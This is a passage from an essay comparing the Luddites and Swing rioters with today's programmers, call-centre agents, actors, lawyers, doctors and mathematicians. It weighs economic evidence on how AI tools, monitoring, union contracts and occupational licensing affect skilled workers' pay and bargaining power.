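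Violence also lost the knitters support for their bill. In April 1812, while they were lobbying for it, two men shot and wounded William Trentham, a hosier who was said to have cut the wages of two women and sneered that they should "tell Ned Ludd". Randall thinks continued disorder in the county helped the hosiers who opposed the bill.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The largest wave of machine-breaking came later, on farms. Threshing, which separates grain from the husk, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking these machines, and the unrest spread to 45 counties. Crowds also burned farm property and demanded higher wages, often in the name of Captain Swing, a fictional leader like Ned Ludd.

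In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They located the machines using farming surveys and advertisements, many of them for the sale or letting of farms, in nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers. Of the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots occurred in 26.1 per cent of those with machines and 13.6 per cent of those without.

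Part of that gap exists because rioters could break threshing machines only in places that had them. But there were more than 3,000 incidents, and rioters attacked only 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, so most of the unrest must have taken other forms.

After allowing for population density, distance from the first riot and other differences, Caprettini and Voth found that each extra threshing machine in a parish was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. This could still be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument, a factor that affects where machines went but should have no other effect on riots. Early threshing machines were worth using only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines but had been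 no calmer before 1830. By this method, each extra machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 riots.

That is at least sixteen times the simple estimate. The simple estimate is too low if farmers avoided machines in parishes prone to unrest. It is also too low because most machines did not appear in newspaper advertisements. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them. The simple comparison therefore counts many parishes that had machines as having none.

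The missing machines also make the larger estimate, 6.4 riots per recorded machine, easy to misread. Other things being equal, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.218 fewer riots and 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with no heavy soil, and the estimate is the first difference divided by the second. If the records caught only one machine in nine everywhere, the true difference was about 0.3 machines, and each machine caused about 0.7 riots. That is still large compared with the average of 0.31 riots per parish. The estimate could also be wrong if wheat-growing parishes had some other trouble in 1830, when the harvest was poor, that they had not had in earlier years.

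The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes into two halves by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, each extra machine was associated with about a third as many additional riots as in the farther half. They suggest that labourers near a growing town could leave instead of fighting. They call this evidence tentative, because they could use only the simple method here, and the "near" parishes were up to 74 kilometres from a centre.

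Threshing was unskilled work, and farmers replaced the men who did it with horse-powered machines that women and boys could operate. The Swing riots are therefore better evidence of how people react to losing their income than of how they react to losing a craft.

The first machine-breakers to face trial, from the Elham valley in Kent, got four days in gaol when they could have been transported for seven years. Griffin thinks this leniency encouraged others to join in. The authorities later punished rioters much more severely, executing 19 people and transporting 505. Farmers soon took back many of the wage rises they had granted, but in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s. Hobsbawm thought these labourers were the most effective machine-breakers of all.

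The evidence that the riots held back technology in general is weaker. In *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier draft of their study, Caprettini and Voth (2017) claimed that patenting and the adoption of technology slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article does not repeat the claim and reports no results on patents.

The labourers probably had an easier task than the croppers, because many farmers did not much want the machines. At Hindon in Wiltshire, an official reported that farmers were putting their machines out in the open for crowds to destroy. The Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked magistrates who had recommended that people stop using them. William Cobbett, who had defended machinery to the Luddites in 1816, now argued that threshing machines were not even profitable, since the men they replaced would be left half-starved and doing useless work. Hobsbawm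 thought it impossible to tell how much of the success was due to the labourers and how much to employers who disliked the machines anyway. But some of these farmers had used threshing machines for decades and gave them up only when the labourers came to break them.

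## Whether AI weakens skilled workers' bargaining power

The farm labourers who broke threshing machines had no rare skill to withhold, so they threatened property. Good programmers and lawyers rarely need to make threats, because an employer who refuses their terms loses work that few other people can do. AI weakens these workers' bargaining power if it makes that loss smaller.

AI could weaken skilled workers' bargaining power in three ways. Employers might replace experts with AI, as factory owners replaced handloom weavers with power looms. AI might help less trained people work nearly as well as experts, as the shearing frame did for people who had never mastered a cropper's shears. Or AI might let employers watch and direct work more closely, as mill owners did once their workers were under one roof.

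One machine could do all three. Factory owners hired women to mind the power looms for lower pay and supervised them closely. The three are still worth separating because different people gain from each. When AI brings novices up to standard, they get work they couldn't get before, but nobody in the trade gains when AI does the work alone. In the bargaining formula, both cases raise v, the profit an employer could make without the expert, so pay falls unless the expert's output rises as much.

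### The hard part and the easy part

The effect depends largely on which of the expert's tasks the machine takes over. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that people can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't. In their model, if a machine takes over the hardest tasks, people who could not do them before can enter the occupation, so pay falls and employment grows. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so pay rises and fewer people qualify.

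Their main examples are two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks used to keep records and work out prices, which took some training. Scanners and stock-control software took over those tasks and left the clerks counting goods and filling shelves. Many more people could do that work, and pay fell by 13 per cent after inflation. Accounting clerks lost the filing and basic arithmetic but still had to reconcile accounts that didn't match, and their pay rose by 39 per cent after inflation.

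Average pay is a poor guide to how an existing clerk fared, though. There were half a million fewer accounting clerks in 2018 than in 1980, and the average would have risen if the worst-paid had left, even without anyone getting a pay rise. If hours per clerk did not change, the total pay of accounting clerks fell by about 5 per cent over that period, while that of inventory clerks more than doubled.

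Autor and Thompson also accept that employers may have needed fewer accounting clerks because each could do more. A clerk who is hard to replace has much more bargaining power than one the employer hardly needs.

The pattern extends beyond those two occupations. Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 American occupations to see which tasks had appeared or disappeared over four decades. They counted a task as expert if its description used rare words specific to a field. Jargon is an imperfect measure of skill, but it predicted pay even among occupations with similar levels of education. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they report that wages rose by 18 per cent when an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation.

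A task can be the expert part of one job and a chore in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is skilled work for an editorial assistant and a nuisance for a professor. Similarly, the scribbling engine took over a side job for Yorkshire journeymen but the whole trade of the West Country scribblers.

### Learning from the best agents

The best-known field study of AI at work found that novices gained most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by online chat for a large American software company. From late 2020 the company gave some of them an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore.

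The company could train only a few people at a time, so agents on the same team got the assistant in different months. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare those who had it with those still waiting. On average, the assistant raised the problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 per cent. The most skilled fifth got no faster overall, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

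The developer had trained the assistant on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of its best agents. The assistant seems to have passed on their methods, because weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. The best agents were therefore helping to train their own competition. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may need to reward people for such contributions.

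All this makes an experienced agent easier to replace. Training a new one costs an American call centre $10,000 to $20,000 by industry estimates, partly because newcomers are slow for months. If newcomers need only two months to reach a standard that used to take more than six, experienced agents have less leverage when they threaten to quit.

The study had no data on individual pay, so it can't show whether this happened. Managers thought some agents had earned larger bonuses; bonuses typically made up 20 to 40 per cent of an agent's income. The managers also warned that the gain might not last, because firms usually raise targets when too many people meet them.

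Newer agents still benefited from the assistant. Customers treated them better, and fewer of these agents left their jobs. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for about three months still worked faster than they had before getting it, though the estimates are rough. Another employer might pay for a skill that workers keep when the software is off.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two experiments from 2023 in which weaker performers also made most of the gains from AI. One involved law students sitting an exam, and the other involved management consultants using GPT-4. The consultants sometimes did worse with GPT-4 on tasks that were beyond the model. We can learn little from either experiment about today's models, or from an exam about what a law firm would pay an experienced partner.

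### Fewer junior programmers

Newer evidence from programming is more mixed. Juniors still seem to benefit more on individual tasks. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, finds this pattern in several studies, while results for senior developers range from gains to losses. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), another review, cites trials at three firms in which 4,867 developers completed about 26 per cent more tasks with AI, and novices gained most. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers working on mature code were about 19 per cent slower with AI but believed they were faster.

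In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) found the reverse of the increase in junior hiring that one might expect. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub, which is owned by Microsoft, Dillon's employer. GitHub launched a business version of its AI assistant, Copilot, in January 2023. Large firms find it easiest to buy new software when they review an existing contract, and these firms had set the dates of their GitHub reviews before Copilot existed. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare firms whose reviews happened to fall early with firms still waiting for theirs. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because the firms that bought Copilot early had already been hiring more.

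A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot and was hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers. The review led only a minority of firms to adopt Copilot, so the effect on those firms must have been larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut their technical hiring by 29 per cent, which would take a typical firm from 55 hires a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced ones did not clearly change. Firms did not lay more people off.

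Autor and Thompson partly foresaw this. They argue in their essay that Copilot does a senior engineer's chores but a junior engineer's main job, writing routine code. They expected lower pay for juniors but possibly more jobs, as people with less technical skill entered the field. At these firms, entry became harder instead. For juniors, Copilot was closer to the power loom, which took over the weavers' work, than to the wide frame, which let less skilled people into the trade. Even if a tool makes a novice much more productive, the novice may not be worth hiring if a senior colleague can use the same tool to do the novice's work in a few minutes.

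Whether senior engineers can now bargain for more is less clear. New recruits to experienced posts had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have a postgraduate degree, which suggests that firms valued expertise more highly. But firms also hired about 13 per cent fewer people from outside into these posts, while filling as many as before from within. An engineer with fewer offers from other companies has worse alternatives when she bargains with her current employer, however much it values her.

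These data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions about it. Newer agents carry out whole tasks and may suit experts better. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers how Microsoft introduced such tools in early 2026. Compared with mid-level engineers, junior engineers had 13 to 14 per cent lower odds of trying GitHub's agent, and one senior grade had 22 per cent higher odds. A developer there thought the tools suited people who can divide work into small pieces and check the results, and doubted that juniors could use them as effectively. But the senior engineers who tried the agent were hardly more likely to keep using it, and the odds of trying a tool don't measure how much people benefit from it.

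AI seems to reduce the differences between people doing the same task, but it may widen the gap between those who decide what to build and those who used to build it for them. Senior engineers are in a good position until AI also gets better at deciding what to build.

### Closer supervision

A handloom weaver working at home could choose when to start and stop. Acemoglu and Johnson, drawing on the historian E. P. Thompson, argue that the factory took this freedom away and put workers under close surveillance. They add that technology which makes monitoring easier can shift income from workers to firms, even if nobody loses a job.

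To see how, suppose a worker could get 40 elsewhere, and that working hard costs her the equivalent of 5. Her employer would sack her for slacking but has only a one-in-four chance of noticing. To make hard work worth her while, the employer has to pay enough above 40 that she fears losing the job:

wage = outside option + cost of effort ÷ chance of being caught = 40 + 5 ÷ 0.25 = 60

If software raises the employer's chance of noticing that a worker is slacking to one in two, a wage of 50 is enough to keep her working. If the employer always notices, 45 is enough, which only just compensates her for the effort. She produces as much as before but earns up to 15 less, so monitoring can lower pay without making her any easier to replace.

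The idea that managers use machines to gain control has a long history in sociology. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces it from Marx to Harry Braverman, who argued in the 1970s that managers break skilled work into simple steps and keep the planning for themselves, a process he called deskilling. Richard Edwards later described "technical control", in which machinery sets the pace of work, as on an assembly line. Office software can exert similar control by recording keystrokes and screens.

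The call-centre assistant could easily serve this purpose. The company already measured how long each chat took, whether it solved the problem and what the customer thought, and the assistant's developer could tell how often each agent followed its suggestions. Agents followed them 38 per cent of the time on average. They were free to ignore them, and nothing in the study suggests that managers punished those who did, but a firm could make following the suggestions another target. Even the best agents followed them more over time, although the assistant slightly worsened their work.

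Monitoring is probably a smaller threat to professionals. Andrew Friedman, another sociologist Qin and Cheon discuss, observed that managers often give skilled workers some freedom because strict control wastes their initiative. A law firm can count the contracts a lawyer drafts in a day, but it may not find out for years whether they were any good. Monitoring could become a greater threat if AI becomes able to assess the quality of the work. For now, the argument about professionals is based more on theory than on evidence.

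### What unions have won

Hollywood's writers and actors have negotiated some of the most detailed limits on AI at work. The writers were on strike for 148 days in 2023, according to Rutgers University's labour school. The A.V. Club reports that the studios promised to disclose any AI-generated material they gave writers and not to force writers to use AI tools. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was on strike from July to November that year. Its 2023 contract required producers to notify the union and bargain before using a "synthetic", a realistic AI-generated performer that does not copy any identifiable actor.

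The Writers Guild of America (WGA) gained few new protections against AI in its 2026 contract. According to the union's summary, a studio that licenses writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the union, which can ask to discuss payment, but the studio does not have to pay anything. Most minimum rates rose by only 1.5 per cent in the first year, and the union's main gain was $280 million in new company contributions to its health fund.

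Fortune (2026) reported that the deal took only weeks and surprised people who remembered the strike. The writers may have settled quickly partly because they had less power this time. When the WGA announced the result of its members' vote in April, its president spoke of winning the contract "in the face of industry contraction". Writers with few other jobs to go to are less able to refuse an offer, and the union used what power it had on health insurance.

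The actors got more. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) summarizes their terms, which include a minimum payment when a producer uses a digital replica that an actor already has. From July 2027, producers will also need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language.

The most interesting clause for bargaining limits the use of replicas during strikes. A producer who needs an actor's consent to use their replica may not use it during a strike in which the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio could keep filming with replicas of the striking actors, and the strike would cost it much less. The clause covers replicas of particular people, so it does not apply to synthetic performers.

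Producers agreed to use a synthetic performer in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value", including over a digital replica of a real actor. Nobody has defined the phrase. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have earned. This makes synthetics risky to use, as frame-breaking did with machines, but by lawful means. Suppose an actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic $5,000. If damages could never exceed the actor's fee, a producer with an 80 per cent chance of losing would expect to pay $40,000, which is less than the $45,000 saved. If an arbitrator might award $200,000, even a 25 per cent chance of losing would bring the expected damages to $50,000, more than the saving.

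The union had been expected to ask the studios to pay into a fund for every synthetic performer, a simpler rule nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the studios would not consider it because they were not yet using synthetic performers. Unions have the most bargaining power before a substitute works well, but that is also when employers can dismiss it as hypothetical.

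These unions had two advantages that the framework knitters lacked. They could strike legally, and one agreement covered all the major studios, so a studio that kept to the terms did not have to fear that another would undercut it. Hosiers who paid the agreed prices in 1811 could be undercut by those who did not. Films made outside the agreement can still compete with Hollywood's, however. Audiences also recognise actors and will pay to see them. A translator working alone for many clients has none of these advantages.

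Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won stronger terms after a three-day strike in October 2024. Their next six-year contract raised wages by about 62 per cent and kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Their bargaining power came less from individual skill than from their ability to disrupt trade, which few office workers could match. One union covered the ports along both coasts, shipping companies could not easily send their cargo elsewhere, and a stoppage became expensive within days.

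### The mechanics who made the looms

In *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*, Goedecke (2026), himself a software engineer, compares programmers to the mechanics who built the power looms rather than to the Luddites. His reason is that programmers have spent decades automating other people's jobs, including those of typists, travel agents and data-entry clerks. About forty years after the Luddites, better machine tools in turn let employers replace the mechanics with boys and labourers, whom the mechanics called "illegal men". The dispute ended in the lockout of 1852, and the men returned to work after four months when their money ran out. *The Times* dismissed their complaint as "merely the cry of the handloom weavers".

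Goedecke has a point that someone who was happy to automate bookkeeping needs a better objection to AI than that it automates work. But programmers could be losing bargaining power whether or not they deserve sympathy, and the mechanics' history supports that worry. Building the machines did not protect the mechanics for long. They lost out to less trained workers, much as the knitters had lost out to colts.

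The mechanics' lack of money seems enough to explain why their protest failed. In a lockout, employers keep workers out until they accept the employers' terms, so the side that can go longer without income has the advantage. Goedecke thinks the protest failed partly because people saw the mechanics as hypocrites, but a hostile newspaper is weak evidence that public opinion decided the outcome.

The charge of hypocrisy also doesn't apply to many of the people who are losing most. In Raymond and Dillon's study, the firms cut back on hiring juniors, and a graduate who can't get a first job has never automated anybody's work. Goedecke concedes that anyone who has not profited from automation is blameless.

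### Cheap proofs

Singh (2026) makes a gloomier comparison in *Mathematicians and Luddites*. He argues that mathematicians are like the textile workers because AI has made proofs much easier to produce, as machines did with cloth. Their status and salaries depended on scarcity, which is disappearing. He expects a few people at the top to do very well for a while, like fashion designers after the decline of hand-made clothing, because hardly anyone else can understand what AI produces. He expects AI to overtake them too eventually.

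Singh is right that proofs have become easier to produce, but mathematicians do not sell proofs as weavers sold cloth. A weaver's income fell as soon as the price per piece did. Many mathematicians work for universities, which pay them partly to teach and never by the theorem. Singh treats status and salary together when he writes of a position "with respect to status and salary", but mathematicians' standing among colleagues could fall long before their salaries do.

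In Autor and Thompson's model, the effect on mathematicians depends on whether finding proofs was the hard part of their job. If it was, more people can now do mathematics, and those who trained for years will have less to set them apart. If choosing worthwhile questions and understanding the answers is harder, mathematicians could become fewer and better paid, as accounting clerks did. Singh predicts something similar for the people at the top, so the disagreement is mostly about how long this would last and how many people it would include.

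A more hopeful reply is that making proofs easier to produce will create new kinds of mathematical work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, found that new work in the past added jobs and also created new kinds of expertise, which employers paid extra for. But Autor and Thompson warn that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose old skills have lost their value. Past machines also could not learn the new work, and Singh expects AI to do so. A mid-career mathematician would be unwise to count on this pattern repeating, though a student choosing what to learn has more reason to.

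## Professional rules on who may do the work

Mathematicians have no legal protection from AI, because anyone may publish a proof. Doctors and lawyers have some, because governments let only licensed people do certain kinds of work. Many English craftsmen once had similar protection. The Luddites wanted employers to obey the old rules, but Parliament repealed most of them between 1809 and 1814.

### The seven-year apprenticeship

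The best known of these rules, the Statute of Artificers of 1563, required people in many trades to have served seven years as apprentices. It covered only trades that existed when it was passed. Framework knitting was probably excluded, because the frame was not successfully introduced until around 1600, according to Griffin. The knitters relied instead on their company's charter, which limited how many apprentices a master could take. According to Binfield, knitters broke a London hosier's machines in 1710 because he had taken on too many apprentices.

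Knitters cared about the limit because apprentices were cheap labour and would later compete with them for work. Knitting Together reports that an average Nottingham knitter earned 10 shillings and sixpence for a four-day week in 1714. Other people entered the trade hoping for the same living, and so many did that standards and earnings fell in its less skilled branches. In 1776–77 knitters in the East Midlands formed an association to resist the influx of apprentices and unqualified workmen. The bill that failed in 1778 would have regulated apprentices as well as wages.

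Woollen workers had their own statutes, including one from the reign of Edward VI that banned the gig mill and one from the reign of Mary I that prohibited hiring workers who had not served an apprenticeship. Many employers ignored the apprenticeship rules. Cunningham explains in *The Industrial Revolution* that people could learn to weave in two or three years, so many of the best workmen had never served seven years. Even in Yorkshire, where weavers saw apprenticeship as a defence against factories, the trustees of the Leeds cloth halls had allowed a customary term of five years. One witness told a parliamentary inquiry that enforcing the Elizabethan Act would put nine-tenths of the existing workmen out of work.

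Parliament suspended prosecutions under the woollen statutes in 1803 while it considered what to do. A Gloucestershire weavers' society with 3,000 members wanted the ban on unapprenticed workers to cover loom-shops too. Parliament instead repealed the statutes in June 1809. According to *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809*, the MP George Rose introduced the repeal, only a year after he had proposed minimum piece rates for cotton weavers.

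### The debate of 1814

Mechanics who wanted to keep and extend the Elizabethan Act formed a committee to make their case (Lewis, 2011, *Repeal of the Statute of Apprentices*). In 1813 petitioners asked Parliament to apply the seven-year rule to every trade, with a fine of £50 a month for breaking it. Rose, who chaired the Commons committee that heard them, thought they had a very strong case. But that year Parliament repealed the Act's wage clauses, and on 27 April 1814 Serjeant Onslow, a barrister, asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill to repeal the apprenticeship clauses too.

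Onslow argued, according to Hansard, that he was protecting workers. Most of them had never served a legal apprenticeship, he said, and the rule exposed the many women in skilled trades to prosecution. He argued that it also trapped people in declining trades. Thousands of Birmingham workers who had made steel buckles and watch-chains had turned to filing gun-locks, and peace with France was about to end that work too. If they could not move to another trade, they would have to live on poor relief.

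Onslow's most damaging claim was that, among those taken to court, "never was an unskilful workman the object of attack". If so, the prosecutions did little to protect customers from bad work. He also noted that all the witnesses, even the pipe-makers, thought seven years hardly long enough to learn their trade, and he asked why they should then fear competition from people who had not served that time.

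A less skilled rival can take work from a better one if buyers can't see the difference when they buy, or can see it but prefer the lower price. Cut-up stockings, for example, sold well enough to ruin the price of good ones.

Rose replied that untrained workers would lower the quality of several trades. He added that people who had paid to learn a trade, knowing the law reserved it for them, were entitled to use that law. Alderman Atkins worried more about training. He said that without a penalty, young people would think themselves competent after one, two or three years. A master loses money teaching a beginner and recovers it later, when the apprentice is skilled but still cheap, so he has less reason to teach someone who can leave early. The arrangement was hard on apprentices. Another member, Lockhart, acknowledged the complaint that they became idle once they could earn good money for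 their masters and none for themselves. He suggested letting magistrates set them a wage.

Peter Moore counted 300,000 signatures in favour of the old law and 2,000 against it. He added that if Parliament admitted unapprenticed people to ribbon-weaving and watchmaking, somebody might ask what right parsons and lawyers had to practise without a seven-year apprenticeship. William Smith gave the petitions little weight because campaigners had gone round the country telling workers that Parliament was about to attack their privileges.

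The repeal, which ended compulsory apprenticeship for weavers, became law on 18 July 1814. Many MPs still thought apprenticeship was a good thing, and Onslow pointed out that it was common even in trades where the law didn't require it. A year later, Parliament passed the Apothecaries Act, which made a five-year apprenticeship compulsory for the apothecaries who treated most ordinary patients.

Onslow was right that the rule kept out competent people. Seven years was far too long for a job that took two or three to learn, and the rule was especially unfair to women, who had little chance of an apprenticeship in many trades. But the rule also supported wages by keeping people out. Pay could fall in a trade that anyone could enter, as it did in cotton handloom weaving. The weakest argument for the rule was that it protected quality. A fully trained knitter on a wide frame made much the same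 cut-up as a colt, so regulating the stockings would have protected buyers better than regulating who made them.

### How a licence divides the saving

Modern occupational licensing, which by law allows only approved people to practise an occupation, can make AI raise a worker's wage instead of cutting it. In the earlier bargaining example, the wage fell from 70 to 50 when a machine could replace the worker. If the law forbids the employer to use the machine without a licensed person, the wage stays at 70. If the machine also raises that person's output from 100 to 140, the wage rises to 90.

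This assumes that the employer can't turn to another licensed person, and AI may make that easier. Imagine a town with 100 lawyers who each work 1,600 hours a year. They take five hours to prepare a document and charge $1,000 for it, so together they produce 32,000 a year. AI then drafts each document for $20, and a lawyer needs only an hour to check and sign it. The same lawyers can now produce 160,000. If they all keep working full time, the price has to fall until clients want that many:

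new price = $1,000 × 5^(−1/e)

where e is the elasticity of demand.

| Elasticity of demand | Price of a document | Lawyer's earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000 | $200 |
| 2 | $447 | $427 |
| 1 | $200 | $180 |
| 0.5 | $40 | $20 |

The lawyers' hourly earnings more than double if the elasticity is 2, but if it is 0.5, there is far too little work for all of them. Few lawyers would work for $20 an hour, so some would leave and the price would not fall all the way to $40.

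Suppose that, without the licence, people with a few months' training could check the drafts just as quickly for $30 an hour. Competition would bring the price down to about $50. The licence therefore costs the client nearly $400 a document when demand is elastic. It hardly matters when demand is inelastic, because in that case there are already more lawyers than the work requires.

A compulsory signature keeps the fee at $1,000 only if something also stops the lawyers from competing. Clients might not compare prices, or the profession might limit how many documents one lawyer may sign. If each lawyer could sign only 320 a year, as many as before, the price would stay at $1,000 and a lawyer would earn $980 for an hour's work. Rules on how closely a professional must supervise AI could have the same effect, even if their only purpose is safety.

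### Pay, prices and quality

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), by Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, compares occupations that some American states license and others do not. It finds that licensing raised wages by about 15 per cent and reduced employment by more than a quarter. Customers paid more but also valued the service more, which offset about 80 per cent of the price increase. The higher wages covered only about 60 per cent of what the required training cost workers.

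So a licence is less valuable than critics often assume, at least for people who must still pay for the training. Those who have already paid for it gain most if AI makes the work quicker while the entry requirements stay the same.

Other evidence on quality is less favourable to licensing. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of twelve studies, and estimated that it raised prices by 3 to 16 per cent. Midwifery is one important exception. Research published in 2020 by Mark Anderson and colleagues found that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent when American states and cities introduced it in the early twentieth century.

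Economists can learn little from this about doctors and lawyers today, because every American state licenses both professions and there is no unlicensed state to compare them with. AI may soon make a different kind of comparison possible.

### Diagnosis by AI

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed simulated patients far more accurately than doctors did. The system imitates a panel of doctors who suggest possible illnesses, decide what to ask and choose which tests to order. Microsoft used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 more typical ones from emergency department records.

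The doctor or the AI began with a short summary of the case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, describes how a separate AI model held the rest of the record and revealed a finding only when asked for it. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the documented one. This format is closer to a doctor's work than the multiple-choice questions researchers have often used. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, said in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that no patient ever came to see him "with a nice summary".

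MAI-DxO got 83 per cent of the hard cases right, while general physicians got 36 per cent with textbooks and the internet and 22 per cent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent. KSL adds that the AI's investigations cost less than the doctors'. One reason may be that it asked more about patients' medical backgrounds before choosing tests, as ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports.

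The hard cases exaggerate the gap that a patient would notice, because the doctors were generalists working alone and would normally consult specialists on such cases. The emergency cases are more worrying for the profession because they are closer to everyday work. But even there, the findings came from existing records. Real patients forget things or describe them badly, and a doctor may notice something in the room that nobody thought to ask about. The simulation also ended at the diagnosis, so it did not test whether patients would have recovered. Microsoft plans to test the system on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with those of physicians.

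The study did not test doctors using MAI-DxO, which is how they would work if a doctor's signature were compulsory. Suppose the AI gets 83 of 100 cases right and a doctor reviews them all. If the doctor corrects 5 of the 17 mistakes but wrongly overrules 8 of the right answers, the total falls to 80. Requiring a signature makes diagnosis safer only if the doctor can tell which answers to doubt, and a doctor who would have solved 36 of the cases alone may find that difficult. The doctor might still be needed to examine the patient, explain the choices and take responsibility.

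In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's signature. The system may not renew controlled drugs, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Renewal is the easy part of prescribing, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. The fee is $4, so patients get most of the saving.

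### Legal advice without a lawyer

American states forbid unlicensed people from practising law, which generally includes advising someone about their case. England requires authorisation only for certain activities, such as conducting litigation, and anyone may charge for legal advice.

The American rule is hardest to defend where it blocks help that no lawyer would have provided. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. Most of these people would use a search engine if they could not use a chatbot. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers in New York to give free advice to people whom debt collectors had sued, mainly on how to fill in a standard form. A federal judge stopped the state from enforcing its licensing rule against the volunteers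 in 2022, but an appeals court overturned that order in 2025.

They can still be cheated. DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The agency said the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. Regulators could punish such false claims without reserving all legal advice for lawyers.

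In May 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts. Named solicitors remain responsible for its work, and the regulator does not allow the system to propose case law, because AI models have often invented precedents. The firm advertised reminder letters from £2, which would buy 36 seconds of a solicitor's time at £200 an hour. Prices can therefore be very low even when a professional must answer for the work, provided one professional is allowed to answer for a great deal of it.

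### Credit for research

Researchers don't need a licence, but journals control who gets credit for research, and researchers' jobs depend on that credit. In January 2023 *Nature* announced that it would not accept an AI model as an author, because authors must be accountable for their work. *Science* at first banned AI-written text, but later that year allowed authors to use it if they disclosed it.

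These rules require a human name on every paper but don't limit how many papers a person may sign. They let scientists take credit for work that AI mostly did, which benefits scientists but does little to reduce the number of papers that referees must read. Accountability is a good reason for the rules in medicine, where a careless author could harm patients. It is a weaker reason in mathematics when a computer has checked the proof, because a human name doesn't make the theorem more certain. Others can still ask a mathematician to explain the proof, however, and a university has good reason to care about that when hiring.

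### Self-interest and the public interest

Professionals who defend their licences usually have money at stake, as the 300,000 petitioners of 1814 did, but that doesn't make them wrong. A better test, suggested by Onslow's remark about prosecutions, is whether the enforcers go after people for doing bad work or for doing good work cheaply. New York's rule fails that test in Upsolve's case, because the state could have waited to see whether the volunteers gave bad advice.

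Liability is a better argument for keeping a professional involved. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Their licences had not prevented the mistake, but the court knew whom to punish, and a lawyer who may lose a licence has a strong reason to check the AI's work. Patients and clients need somebody who will pay when things go wrong. The company that sells the AI could fill that role if the law made it liable and required it to carry insurance. A licence adds most where money cannot repair the harm, as in surgery or a criminal trial.

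Atkins's worry about training has become more serious. Junior doctors and lawyers learn partly by doing simple work under supervision, and AI can do more and more of that work. If employers hire fewer juniors, as the firms that adopted Copilot did, few people may be able to judge whether the AI is right in twenty years. A compulsory signature does not solve this, because each firm can hire experienced people someone else trained. The seven-year bond did address it, at the apprentice's expense. A levy on firms that use AI for junior work could pay for supervised training instead, and clients would keep most of the saving from AI.

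## Firms' control over access to the machines

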